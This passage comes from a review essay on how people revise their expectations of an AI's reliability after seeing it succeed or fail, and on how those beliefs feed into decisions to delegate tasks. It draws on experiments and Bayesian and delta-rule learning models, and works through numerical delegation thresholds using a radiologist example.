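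People clearly adjusted their expectations more in response to the AI's record than to the dice's. It is uncertain whether they adjusted them less than in response to a person's record, because the paper's two tests gave different results. A test that ranked participants by their individual scores found no significant difference between the AI and human groups, while a regression on all 19,440 separate decisions found a significantly stronger reaction to the human record.

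Herold and colleagues rely on the regression rather than the ranking test and conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human". The regression accounts for differences in how often participants say yes, but not in how strongly they react to a record. If people do differ in how strongly they react, the 24 decisions per person contain less independent information than the regression assumes, and small differences can look more certain than they are. The ranking test avoids this problem by using one score per person, so it seems safer to say that the experiment didn't separate the two.

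The scores also do not measure conservatism, since a yes-or-no answer does not show how much someone's expectation changed. Two people could both be coherent even if one switches her answer after a small change and the other never switches despite a larger one. The first person's expectation might move from 49 to 51 percent, so she should switch. The second might start at 90 percent with a prior strength of 20, and after seeing two successes in eight she should still expect success 71 percent of the time, so she should never switch.

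The dice are the only case where we can work out roughly how much the record should have changed people's expectations. Participants knew that the threshold was the same for all rolls in a record. If every threshold from one to six was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply a 70 percent chance of another success, and two in eight imply 30 percent. For five and three successes, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. A participant who assumed equally likely thresholds and reasoned consistently would have switched on every pair and scored 1, far above the actual average of 0.30. Many people presumably reasoned that past rolls don't affect future ones, which is true, but the earlier rolls were still evidence about the threshold.

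The share-price predictions were probably much less informative. The forecasters knew only whether a share had risen or fallen on each of the previous five days, so a good run was likely to be mostly luck. Yet people reacted to these records about twice as strongly as to the dice. They seem to have changed their expectations more when they thought the source was skilled, and they were ready to think this of an AI.

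Herold and colleagues also tested whether the order of results matters. It shouldn't under the Beta-binomial model, which assumes a constant success rate, so that only the number of successes counts. The researchers compared records with the same results in reverse order, so that most of the successes came either early or late. For dice, people were 14 percentage points less likely to count on another success when the successes had come late. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. For the AI, the average difference was close to zero. The regression did find a small but significant effect in the same direction as for the dice, so if anything, people thought the AI was less likely to succeed again when its successes were recent. They showed no sign of believing it had a "hot hand", as sports fans do when a player scores several times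 in a row.

### Learning from one result at a time

The order of an AI's results matters much more when people give an estimate after each one. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which a total of 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated advisor. After each of 120 or 160 classifications, the students learned whether the advisor had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. Their estimates depended strongly on whether it had just been right.

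The researchers fitted eight models of learning to each student's estimates. One was the Beta-binomial model. Another was the *delta rule*, a standard model in psychology, in which a person closes a fixed fraction of the distance between her expectation and the result:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (result − old expectation)

The Bayesian step has the same form as the delta rule, but its fraction is 1/(n + t), which shrinks as results come in. The delta rule's fraction, a, stays the same, so the latest result always counts for more than any earlier one.

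The best model overall was a version of the delta rule with two speeds. It assumes that a person keeps both a slow-moving and a fast-moving estimate. She normally reports the slow one, but if the two differ enough, she takes this as a sign that something has changed and reports the fast one.

In one experiment, a group whose advisor was right 90 percent of the time at first had an average starting expectation of 78 percent. On average, the slow estimate moved 3 percent of the way toward each outcome and the fast one 35 percent, and people switched from reporting the slow estimate to the fast one when the two were more than 31 points apart. For a person with these average values, one success raises the slow estimate to just under 79 percent and the fast one to about 86. She reports the slow one, so her answer rises by less than a point. After one failure instead, the estimates are 76 and 51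 percent, still close enough for her to report the slow one. After a second failure they are 73 and 33 percent, and her answer drops to 33.

These are averages, and no individual student may have behaved exactly like this. Still, a Bayesian would move 3 percent of the distance on the first step if her prior were worth about 32 observations, which is a strong prior for a machine she has just encountered.

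The Beta-binomial model did poorly. For 83 percent of the students, one model was clearly better than the others, and the Beta-binomial model was the best for only 0 to 9 percent of these students, depending on the condition. This doesn't necessarily mean the students were irrational, because giving old results less weight makes sense when accuracy can change. The advisor's accuracy shifted without warning in seven of the eight conditions. Even in the one condition where it stayed at 75 percent, the Beta-binomial model was the best for only 4 percent, but those students couldn't have known that the accuracy would stay the same. People who use software that updates itself can't know this either.

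The changing accuracy may be one reason the students responded to recent results but Herold's participants did not. Another is that Herold's participants saw all eight results at once, so they had no running estimate to revise.

A model in which people never learn fit best for up to 47 percent of the students in a single condition, so flat estimates also occurred outside the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Strickland and colleagues note that a slider that stays at the previous answer may discourage small changes, but the students' slider went back to 50 each time, so they had to enter every answer afresh.

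In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues, who ran the AI experiment, sorted 656 sets of ten estimates by the learning model that described each set best. A model with no change fit the most sets, at 36 percent. A delta rule with different learning speeds for good and bad news about the AI came next, at 26 percent. However, ten estimates are too few to be sure which model a person followed. When the researchers simulated people who followed the good-and-bad-news rule, their method identified them correctly only 40 percent of the time.

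All these models count every success as 1, but AI systems often state how confident they are, which changes what a success means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. They earned a cent for each correct judgement. These judgements measure belief, although Li and Steyvers call a quantity in their model "baseline trust".

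In that model, each result changes both the person's general expectation of the AI and the weight she gives to its confidence. A success at 90 percent confidence raises both. A success at 20 percent confidence raises the general expectation but lowers the weight, because the AI was right after indicating that it was probably wrong. A success without a confidence score can raise only the general expectation.

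Participants learned quickly when the AI was overconfident, and the share of correct judgements rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. They had more trouble when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that condition, 44 percent failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other conditions. They had started out believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, and their later judgements suggest that they stopped relying on this belief but didn't adopt the opposite one.

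Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, applied a learning model to reliance. Their participants tried to spot deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made forgeries, with advice from an AI. The advice improved their performance equally whether they got it straight away or after making a first judgement. According to the model, their willingness to agree with the AI rose and fell over time, depending on how capable they expected it to be. This implies, as the delta rule does, that a success everyone expected should do little to raise trust in an AI.

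### Too little or too much

Research on conservatism began with experiments that didn't involve machines. In a well-known 1968 example by the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag of poker chips is 70 percent red and 30 percent blue, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people estimate a 70 to 80 percent chance that it is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97 percent.

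Other psychologists found the opposite error. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a "belief in the law of small numbers", the tendency to expect a small sample to look much like the whole it comes from. A person who reasons this way and sees an AI succeed on a single attempt would conclude that it nearly always succeeds.

The same person may make both errors, depending on how strong the evidence is. The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler argued this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), using data from experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people usually know in which direction to change their expectations but not how far, so people make a moderate change, which is too large when the evidence is weak and too small when it is strong.

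A single success is usually weak evidence. In the radiologist's case, a good system is only one and a half times as likely to succeed as a weak one. A red chip is stronger evidence for Edwards's participants, since it is two and one third times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other. The success should move the radiologist's expectation by only three points, which would be easy to overshoot. This research suggests that people would react too strongly to a first success.

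The slope of 0.52 does not refute that prediction, because it mostly reflects people whose benchmarks move a lot. Suppose one participant has a weak prior. Her hypothetical answers are 30 points apart, but her real reactions to success and failure are only 12 points apart, so she underreacts. Another participant has a strong prior and overreacts, with hypothetical answers 5 points apart and real reactions 7 points apart. Their individual slopes are 0.4 and 1.4, but the pooled slope is 0.43. The first participant counts 36 times as much as the second, because influence grows with the square of the gap between hypothetical answers. Overreaction among people with firm opinions could therefore have little effect on the pooled slope.

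The reports that didn't change are harder to reconcile with the prediction. If people generally overreacted to weak evidence, their reports should have moved visibly after results that warranted only tiny changes, but most of the time they didn't move at all. A difference between the tasks may matter here. Someone who sees chips drawn from a bag has to come up with a number, while someone who has just rated an AI can repeat their last rating.

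The most likely pattern is that a majority of people keep their estimate after one success and a minority change it, perhaps by too much. Nobody has yet shown how far that minority moves after a success, as opposed to after successes and failures together. With such a mix, the average alone could easily be misleading. If two out of three radiologists stayed at 75 percent and the third moved to 84, their average would match the benchmark of 78 percent even though none of them had updated correctly.

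## Which new cases people think the success speaks for

Biswas and colleagues asked about another sentence after a sentence and another picture after a picture, so their participants always knew that the next case was of the same kind. People usually have to judge for themselves whether a new case is of the same kind. For example, after seeing the system find a tumour in one adult's chest, the radiologist may have to read a scan of a child's chest or of a knee.

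### The connections people see

Vafa and colleagues surveyed people to measure how a language model's answer to one question changes what they expect of it on another, collecting 18,972 before-and-after judgments. They drew the questions from 79 tasks that developers use to compare models, ranging from law and chemistry to film recommendations.

Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs that would. After each round of the survey, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change estimates, and drew most of the next round from the pairs it ranked highest. Two thirds of the final 492 pairs came from the 1 percent that BERT ranked most likely to change an estimate, and the rest from the 1 percent it ranked least likely. Even so, a majority of respondents changed their estimate for only 43 percent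 of the pairs.

The changes followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified the one that had 81 percent of the time, using the text of the questions and whether the model had answered correctly. A formula that used only the correctness of the answer was right 60 percent of the time. For successes alone, BERT reached 86 percent, while a formula that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 68 percent. People evidently see connections between questions that the subject names don't capture.

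Some of these connections are easy to guess. BERT predicts that a correct answer about a television sitcom doesn't raise people's confidence in a model's arithmetic, and that a correct answer to a simple question about colour raises their confidence in its chemistry only a little. Some participants also gave reasons for their estimates, such as "This question is just math, it should know".

People can agree about these connections and still be wrong. In a smaller survey on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but didn't say which. Participants' confidence that whoever gave an answer would also get the other question right was a good guide for people but a poorer one for language models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that people judge AI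 by connections they have learned from experience with other people.

### When a stronger model does worse

Mistaken connections can make a better model worse to use, because people may give it harder work. For example, the hypothetical model that fails only at single-variable calculus is at least as good on every question as a weaker one that can do only arithmetic. A user might give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it would get everything right. If the stronger model impresses her so much that she gives it equal amounts of arithmetic and both kinds of calculus, it will get a third of the problems wrong.

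Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models where one can do everything the other can, the stronger model can still give users worse results, provided that neither model is always right or always wrong. The proof only requires imagining a user who asks the stronger model a question it gets wrong and the weaker model a question it gets right, so it doesn't show that real users cause such reversals.

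The researchers scored eight models using a points system. A user earns one point for giving the model a question it gets right, and α points for withholding a question it would get wrong. To earn the most points, she should give the model a question when she thinks its chance of success is above α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99, as it might be for medical advice. The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about a model's chance of success on each question, then divided each model's points by the most that a user with perfect knowledge of that model could have earned.

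GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, scored best at the 50 percent threshold, with 0.569, and was still best at 90 percent. At 99 percent it scored worst, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The score supports a narrower conclusion, because the gap between the best and the worst model is only 0.013 and is reported without margins of error. When α is 99, nearly all the points come from questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. Because the researchers divided each score by the model's own maximum, making fewer mistakes barely raises a model's score.

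Suppose a weak model gets 60 questions in 100 wrong, and people give it a 61 percent chance of being right on each of those. A strong model gets 25 wrong, and people give it a 62 percent chance on those. The score in effect assumes that people hand over questions in proportion to their beliefs, so they would get about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 16 from the strong one. The strong model would still score slightly lower. A user who insisted on 99 percent confidence wouldn't hand over any of these questions. In the data, people were slightly more confident about GPT-4's mistakes than about weaker models' mistakes, which is natural if they had seen GPT-4 succeed more often.

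All eight models date from 2023, and no later study seems to have repeated the survey with current ones, but later work supports the premise that AI systems have gaps where people don't expect them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes one kind of gap, which Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding" in 2025. A model may define "metaphor" correctly and then fail to pick out the metaphors in a set of examples, a task that a person who understood the definition would find easy. Almost anyone who saw the model give the definition would wrongly expect it to pick out the metaphors too.

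*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes such gaps mathematically. In this economic model, the AI has the correct answers at scattered points along a line and estimates everything in between, so it is least reliable in the middle of wide gaps. Users want to know how reliable it is on their own question, but they usually see only signs of its overall quality. Those signs overstate its reliability, because a question is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. If a line has one gap of 1 centimetre and one of 9, the average gap is 5 centimetres, but nine questions in ten fall in the wide one.

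A more capable AI covers more points, so it does better on average, but the gaps between those points still vary in size. A user who can tell where the gaps are can benefit from the AI even in areas where using it blindly would be a mistake. Gans shows that users can be slow to learn where the gaps are. One success suggests that the AI covers a point nearby, but the user still can't tell how wide the next gap is.

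### What carries over between tasks

The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people generalise cautiously, but the experiment by Biswas and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Participants in the experiment did grammar, travel and picture tasks with the same AI, in random order, and stated a prior before each one. Each additional 10 points in a participant's final belief about one task went with a prior for the next task that was 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. This is *carry-over*, in which results on one kind of task affect expectations about another.

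Biswas and colleagues consider it irrational to carry any beliefs about the AI over from one task to the next, because the tasks are unrelated and AI systems do some things much better than others. But the same AI did all three tasks, and someone who thinks that AI systems differ in general quality should learn something about its travel planning from how well it handles grammar.

Suppose a participant thinks the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI gets 90 percent of grammar questions and 76 percent of travel plans right, while a weak one gets 50 and 64 percent right. She therefore starts by expecting 70 percent on both tasks. After several grammar questions, she is 75 percent sure that the AI is strong, so she now expects 80 percent on grammar. For travel planning, she should expect three quarters of 76 plus one quarter of 64, or 73 percent. Her expectation has risen by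 10 points for grammar and 3 for travel planning, the same carry-over as in the main analysis.

How much trust she should carry over depends on how closely she thinks the two abilities go together, as in the covariance formula. If strong and weak AIs differed as much on travel as on grammar, all 10 points should carry over. Resetting completely is rational only for someone who thinks skill at one task is no guide to skill at the other. Biswas and colleagues didn't ask participants how closely they thought the abilities were related, so we can't tell from their result whether people carried over too much or too little.

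In this experiment, however, coherent carry-over made people less well calibrated. The AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures, so its accuracy averaged 45 percent on the task after pictures and 75 percent on the task after grammar. Participants had no way of knowing that good results on one task predicted worse results on the next.

Some or all of the 3 to 4 points may also not be carry-over. People who think well of AI in general tend to finish one task with a high estimate and begin the next with another, even if the first estimate has no effect on the second. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a prior about 8 points higher. The main analysis allows for differences between people, but it makes the unlikely assumption that these differences are unrelated to how people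 felt at the end of the previous task.

An analysis in the appendix avoids this problem by comparing each participant only with herself. The carry-over then drops to 0.4 points for every 10, too little to distinguish from zero. But this comparison probably errs in the other direction and underestimates any real carry-over. Because beliefs changed slowly, a participant who happens to begin her second task with a high estimate will tend to end it with one too. Her third prior then looks low compared with her second, even though it follows a high belief.

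The random order of the tasks gives better evidence, because it can't depend on anyone's personality. For each point of accuracy the AI had on the previous task, people's prior for the next task was 0.088 points higher. The AI was 60 points more accurate on pictures than on grammar, so coming from pictures raised the next prior by about 5 points. If the two groups' beliefs were about 20 points apart by then, as such slow updating would roughly produce, about a quarter of the difference carried over. That is close to the main estimate, so the carry-over is probably real, though the pictures may also have made a better impression for reasons other than accuracy.

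These results are compatible with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which many beliefs did not change. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70 percent of the time on grammar, gives that expectation as much weight as ten earlier answers, and applies three tenths of any change in it to travel questions. A single success raises her expectation by 2.7 percentage points for grammar and 0.8 for travel. Few people would report a change that small. After ten trials, the change can be large enough to notice.

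In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured more directly how strongly people think an AI's abilities in different areas are correlated. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person, and two thirds of them then learned the real scores. The researchers analysed the estimates with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that explains scores by the test-taker's ability and the questions' difficulty.

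A model in which people credit the AI with a separate ability for each topic fitted participants' estimates better than one with a single general ability. But they thought the AI's four abilities were much more closely linked than another person's, although the actual links were similar for both. When a weak AI did worse than expected overall, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low. After all 16 sets, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

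The design makes it hard to call this expectation a mistake. To match the AI's scores to those of people, the researchers chose a language model separately for each topic, so "the AI" could be several models. A participant who expected one system's abilities to rise and fall together would have been wrong about this combination but might have been right about any of the models in it. The experiment still shows that people expect performance on one topic to carry over to others more for an AI than for a person. The same success should therefore raise their expectations on other topics more when it comes from an AI.

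### Hard successes and easy ones

How far people generalize from an AI's success may also depend on how difficult the problem was. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people think of an AI as having a level of ability and of each problem as having a level of difficulty, and expect success more often when ability is higher or difficulty is lower. A success on a hard problem is then better evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, because even a weak AI usually solves easy problems. On this view, people generalize from one subject to another only as far as they think both draw on the same ability. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is why people in the survey by Vafa and colleagues often saw no connection between questions.

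Suppose a strong AI solves 99 percent of easy problems and 90 percent of hard ones, while a weak AI solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. A person who thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak gives it a 65 percent chance of solving a hard problem. If she sees it solve an easy problem, the probability that it is strong rises only to 52 percent, because a weak AI was almost as likely to succeed, and her estimate for the hard problem rises to 66 percent. If she sees it solve a different hard problem instead, the probability that it is strong rises to 69 percent and her estimate for the first one to 75 percent.

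This reasoning is sound as long as the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. That assumption is human projection, which Dreyfuss and Raux represent as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, people know exactly what the AI finds difficult. At 1, they go entirely by what people find difficult.

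Projection can make people learn too little from a success. Suppose that a problem's difficulty for people doesn't affect how well the AI does, so that the strong kind gets 90 percent of all problems right and the weak kind 40 percent. An easy success is then as informative as a hard one, and either should raise the estimate from 65 to 75 percent. Someone who projects raises it only to 66 percent after an easy success.

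To test their theory, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 percent of the problems right, compared with 67 percent for people, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the easiest problems and about a fifth of the hardest.

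In the first part of the experiment, 911 participants each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The average estimate was 80 percent, close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, but estimates ranged from around 90 percent for the easiest problems to 65 percent for the hardest. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones. Trying the problems first may have made them think more about difficulty than they otherwise would.

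Of these estimates, 43 percent were exactly 100 percent, compared with 14 percent when a separate group made predictions about a person. Few participants answered 100 percent every time. A success can't raise an estimate of 100 percent, and under Bayes' rule a failure wouldn't lower it either if the participant were completely certain. Many of the participants who gave this answer presumably meant "almost certainly".

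The second part, with 809 participants in the AI group, measured how participants updated their estimates. The researchers asked about one of the ten hardest problems so that estimates had room to rise. The problem participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on was either very easy or very hard. In the cases where it succeeded, about 7 percent of people had got the easy problems wrong and about 87 percent had got the hard ones wrong.

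Participants raised their expectations more after a success on a hard problem than after one on an easy problem. Their estimates rose by a further 0.164 points for each extra percentage point of difficulty (standard error 0.028), or about 13 points over the 80-point gap between the easy and hard problems. In the group that made predictions about a person, the difference was about 16 points. The 13-point difference doesn't show how much either kind of success raised expectations, or whether participants raised them more than their own priors justified.

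Dreyfuss and Raux point out that similarity could also explain this result. Participants always predicted the AI's performance on a hard problem, which is more similar to another hard problem than to an easy one. They may have thought that an AI that can solve one hard problem can solve another, without drawing any conclusion about its overall ability. The results for failures fit a mixture of the two explanations. Difficulty had only about half as large an effect after failures, at 0.076 points. Failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability, but an easy problem is less similar to the hard one in the prediction task, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

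An experiment that asked people about an easy problem could separate the explanations. If people reason from ability, success on a hard problem should still raise their expectations more than success on an easy one, but if they go by similarity, the easy success should raise them more. However, people already gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems, so a success could raise that estimate only a little.

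It is also unclear how strongly people project human difficulty onto AI. For each point of difficulty, estimates fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 for people, which could mean that participants thought human difficulty mattered only half as much to an AI. But they also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people, and difficulty may matter less to a better solver. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for people fell by 0.35 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT, so the difference may come mainly from people's higher opinion of AI.

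The trivia experiment showed less sign of projection. Kelly and colleagues found that participants who got no feedback predicted lower scores for another person if they thought they had done badly on a set themselves, but predicted similar scores for the AI however well they thought they had done. People may think of an AI as looking facts up, so that a fact's obscurity makes little difference. But a mathematics problem has to be worked out, so people may find it more natural that the AI would struggle where they do.

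People also project their preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted what a generative AI would choose in various decision problems, and their predictions leaned towards what they would choose themselves. Another 300 people predicted other people's choices. Depending on the problem, the link between people's own choices and their predictions was between 0.63 and 1.24 times as strong for AI as for other people. People seem to predict AI and human choices in much the same way, but their average predictions were much less accurate for AI.

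### Whether human difficulty is a good guide

Judging what AI can do by what people find difficult is a mistake only if different things are difficult for AI. The ChatGPT of August 2023 is long out of date, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer models partly share people's difficulties. *HUME* (2025) compared the scores of people and language models on 19 combinations of a language task and a language. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of scores put the combinations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, was 0.52 overall and 0.47 for GPT-5.

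How closely a model's difficulties match people's depends on the kind of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. The correlation with human accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for models trained to reason step by step, but close to zero for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions. The model whose difficulties most closely matched people's was not the most accurate, so users can't assume that a better model will fail in more human-like ways.

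Models also fail at some tasks that people find easy. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models the small tasks that economists pay people to do in experiments. All the models did the additions perfectly, but they did badly at counting the zeros in a large grid, which is less demanding for people. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed some words, including "data" and "papa", more than 92 percent of the time, although over 80 percent of people found them. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on Japanese quiz questions. The models had more trouble than people with numerical answers and with answers that have no Wikipedia article.

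AI models can also solve problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that people got right. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18 percent of the puzzles on which all three judgments were wrong and 47 percent of those on which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles on which all three were wrong. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason.

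How hard people find a task is therefore a better guide to these models' performance than it was to ChatGPT's in mathematics in 2023, but none of the studies used the same school problems, so the difference may come from the tasks as much as from the models. When a model gets nearly everything right, as all 23 did with addition, difficulty can't predict much because there are hardly any failures.

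It matters more to the radiologist whether the system has trouble with the same scans as her colleagues than whether it has trouble with the same tasks. She may know that, like them, it is better at reading chest scans than at writing letters to patients, but not know whether it misses the same tumours. If it does, finding a faint tumour is much better evidence of its ability than finding an obvious one, but if it is responding to a mark left by the scanner, how faint the tumour is makes no difference to the evidence.

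The results of other AI systems might help her tell which scans are hard for this one. In the English word puzzles, those that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others. The average correlation between models was 0.457, higher than the correlation between any model and people, though the two comparisons used slightly different measures, so the gap is uncertain. But if scans follow the same pattern, a scan that other systems have misread would be a harder test for hers than one that her colleagues found difficult.

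## From expecting success to delegating again

Suppose the radiologist is convinced the second scan is the same kind of case as the first, and she has raised her estimate of the system's success rate. She should hand over the second scan if that estimate is higher than her own success rate, as long as right and wrong answers count the same whether she or the system gives them.

### When an error in belief changes the choice

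Someone who knows nothing about an AI might give it a 50 percent chance of success, with a prior strength of two. After one success, she should expect 67 percent. If she moves only half as far, the average that Biswas and colleagues measured, she stops at 58 percent. If she would get such cases right 60 percent of the time herself, she would delegate the next case at 67 percent but keep it at 58. Her slow updating then lowers her chance of a right answer by 7 percentage points.

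The error changes the choice only for people whose own accuracy is between 58 and 67 percent, and it lowers their accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. A large overreaction can do more damage. If the success raises a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy to 90 percent, she will delegate even if her own accuracy is 85 percent, and lose 18 points.

A person who is right 60 percent of the time but thinks she is right 70 percent of the time will also keep the case rather than delegate it, even if she has correctly updated her estimate of the AI's chance of success to 67 percent. An observer who sees only her choice can't distinguish her from someone who learned too little from the AI's earlier success.

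### Costs, checks, trials and control

Delegating usually saves time, which lowers the threshold. Let p be the AI's expected success and q the person's own, G the gain from a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one, and s the value of the time saved. Delegating is then the better choice when

p > q − s / (G + L)

If a right answer gains 5 points, a wrong one loses 5 and the time saved is worth 1, the threshold falls from 60 to 50 percent, and even the slow updater should delegate. If the gain and loss are ten times as large, it falls only to 59 percent, and she should keep the case. If delegating saves no time, the size of the stakes doesn't matter, because the gain and loss are the same whether the person or the AI answers.

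The threshold for delegating rises if an AI's mistake is worse for the user than the user's own. Suppose the radiologist's hospital would blame her more for a tumour the system missed after she delegated than for one she missed herself, so that she loses 10 points for the system's mistake and 5 for her own. If time doesn't matter and she is right 60 percent of the time, she should delegate only if she puts the system's chance of being right above 73 percent, so even a perfect update to 67 percent would not be enough.

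Often a person can also use the AI's answer but check it first. Suppose she considers the effort of checking as bad as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose also that a check always reveals whether the AI is wrong, and that when it is, she solves the problem herself with her usual 60 percent success. She should then skip the check only if the AI is right more than 92 percent of the time, because below that, the errors she could fix outweigh the effort. A person can therefore think highly of an AI, see it succeed and still have good reason not to delegate fully. People do seem to value the chance to look first. In a study that AIhub describes, more than 1,000 people considered hypothetical decisions about dating and shares, and they accepted an algorithm more readily if they could see its choices before any money was invested.

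Delegating can also be worthwhile as a trial. Before the first success, the person in the example expects 50 percent from the AI and 60 from herself, so trying it lowers her expected result by 10 points. But she thinks it has an even chance of succeeding, and if it does, she can expect 7 points more from it than from herself on every later case. That averages about 3 points per later case, so the trial makes up for the initial loss after three of them. Similar reasoning applies to the slow updater at 58 percent. Another success would raise her estimate to about 62, so she should delegate again if she has at least two more cases after this one. A trial is pointless only if she will see the AI's results anyway, for instance because the hospital runs the system on every scan.

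Some people like deciding for themselves. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) cite earlier research showing that people overestimate their own ability and will pay to be in charge. In the published version of their experiment, *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control* (2025), participants solved tasks and chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer, on a partner's answer or on a lottery between the two. They preferred their own answer to the partner's, but not to the lottery. They may have minded handing control to a particular person more than giving up control itself. The partner was human, so people might feel differently about an AI.

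If a person values control as much as 10 points of accuracy, her threshold for delegating rises from 60 to 70 percent, and she will keep the case even after correctly raising her estimate of the AI's accuracy to 67 percent. Slow learning, overconfidence, fear of blame and a desire for control can all lead people to refuse to delegate, so researchers need to measure beliefs as well as choices to tell these causes apart.

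### How closely choices follow beliefs

In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants chose before each trial whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer for them, without seeing its answer. They had already estimated the AI's chances of success and rated their confidence in their own ability.

Participants delegated more when they expected more of the AI and less when they were more confident in themselves. In an analysis that included both estimates, the odds of delegating were 21 percent higher when belief in the AI was 10 points higher, and 14 percent lower when self-confidence was 10 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI is the main influence, but the evidence for that ranking is weak because the underlying coefficients, 1.92 and −1.54, each have a standard error of about 0.33. Under the threshold rule, only the gap between the two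 estimates matters, so the two effects should be equally large, and they may well be.

However, the choices were much less clear-cut than the rule predicts. Expecting 40 points more of the AI would raise a participant's chance of delegating from 50 percent to only 68 percent. Rough guesses on the belief scale would make the relationship look weaker, as would differences in how much people care about effort or control. Trust also seems to matter separately. Among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with about one-third higher odds of delegating.

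Belief mattered least for the picture questions, which participants were already most willing to delegate. When belief was ten points higher, the odds of delegating were 23 percent higher for a grammar question, 15 percent higher for a travel plan and 12 percent higher for a picture question. Biswas and colleagues attribute the weaker link for picture questions to a ceiling, since people who nearly always delegate have little room to delegate more. But a ceiling doesn't by itself shrink an effect on the odds, because going from delegating 90 percent of the time to 95 percent more than doubles them. Perhaps some participants delegated every picture question regardless of what they believed.

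These results allow a rough estimate of how much one success increases delegation by raising a person's confidence that the AI will succeed. A person who starts out 50 percent confident, with a prior strength of two, becomes 17 points more confident if she updates fully. If her chance of delegating was 50 percent, it rises to 58 percent. With half the update, it rises to 54 percent. If she instead starts out 80 percent confident, with a prior strength of ten, and makes half the update, she gains less than one point of confidence, and her chance of delegating hardly changes. The estimate assumes that a change in one person's confidence affects delegation as much as an equal difference in confidence between people, which the experiment doesn't establish.

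A success might also directly affect the choice to delegate, for example by making delegation feel safe, even if the person's stated belief stays the same. Biswas and colleagues planned to test whether the AI's correctness on the previous trial predicted delegation, but they report neither a result nor how often people delegated again after doing so successfully. Their data could show whether success affects delegation, because they placed the AI's errors at random. One could compare participants who had just delegated and seen a success with those who had just delegated and seen a failure. Participants saw the AI's answer even when they had answered themselves, so they didn't need to delegate to learn about the AI.

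*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about hypothetical everyday tasks, also calls for studies of whether people keep the same limits on an AI's authority after delegating successfully. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists an experiment planned for February 2026 in which people get good or bad feedback on a financial adviser, labelled as an AI or a bank, before deciding about delegation. Its entry lists it as in development.

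### All or nothing

When a person sees an AI's results only on the cases she gives it, her choice of cases limits what she can learn about it. Dreyfuss and Raux analysed what happens over time if she judges how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for humans.

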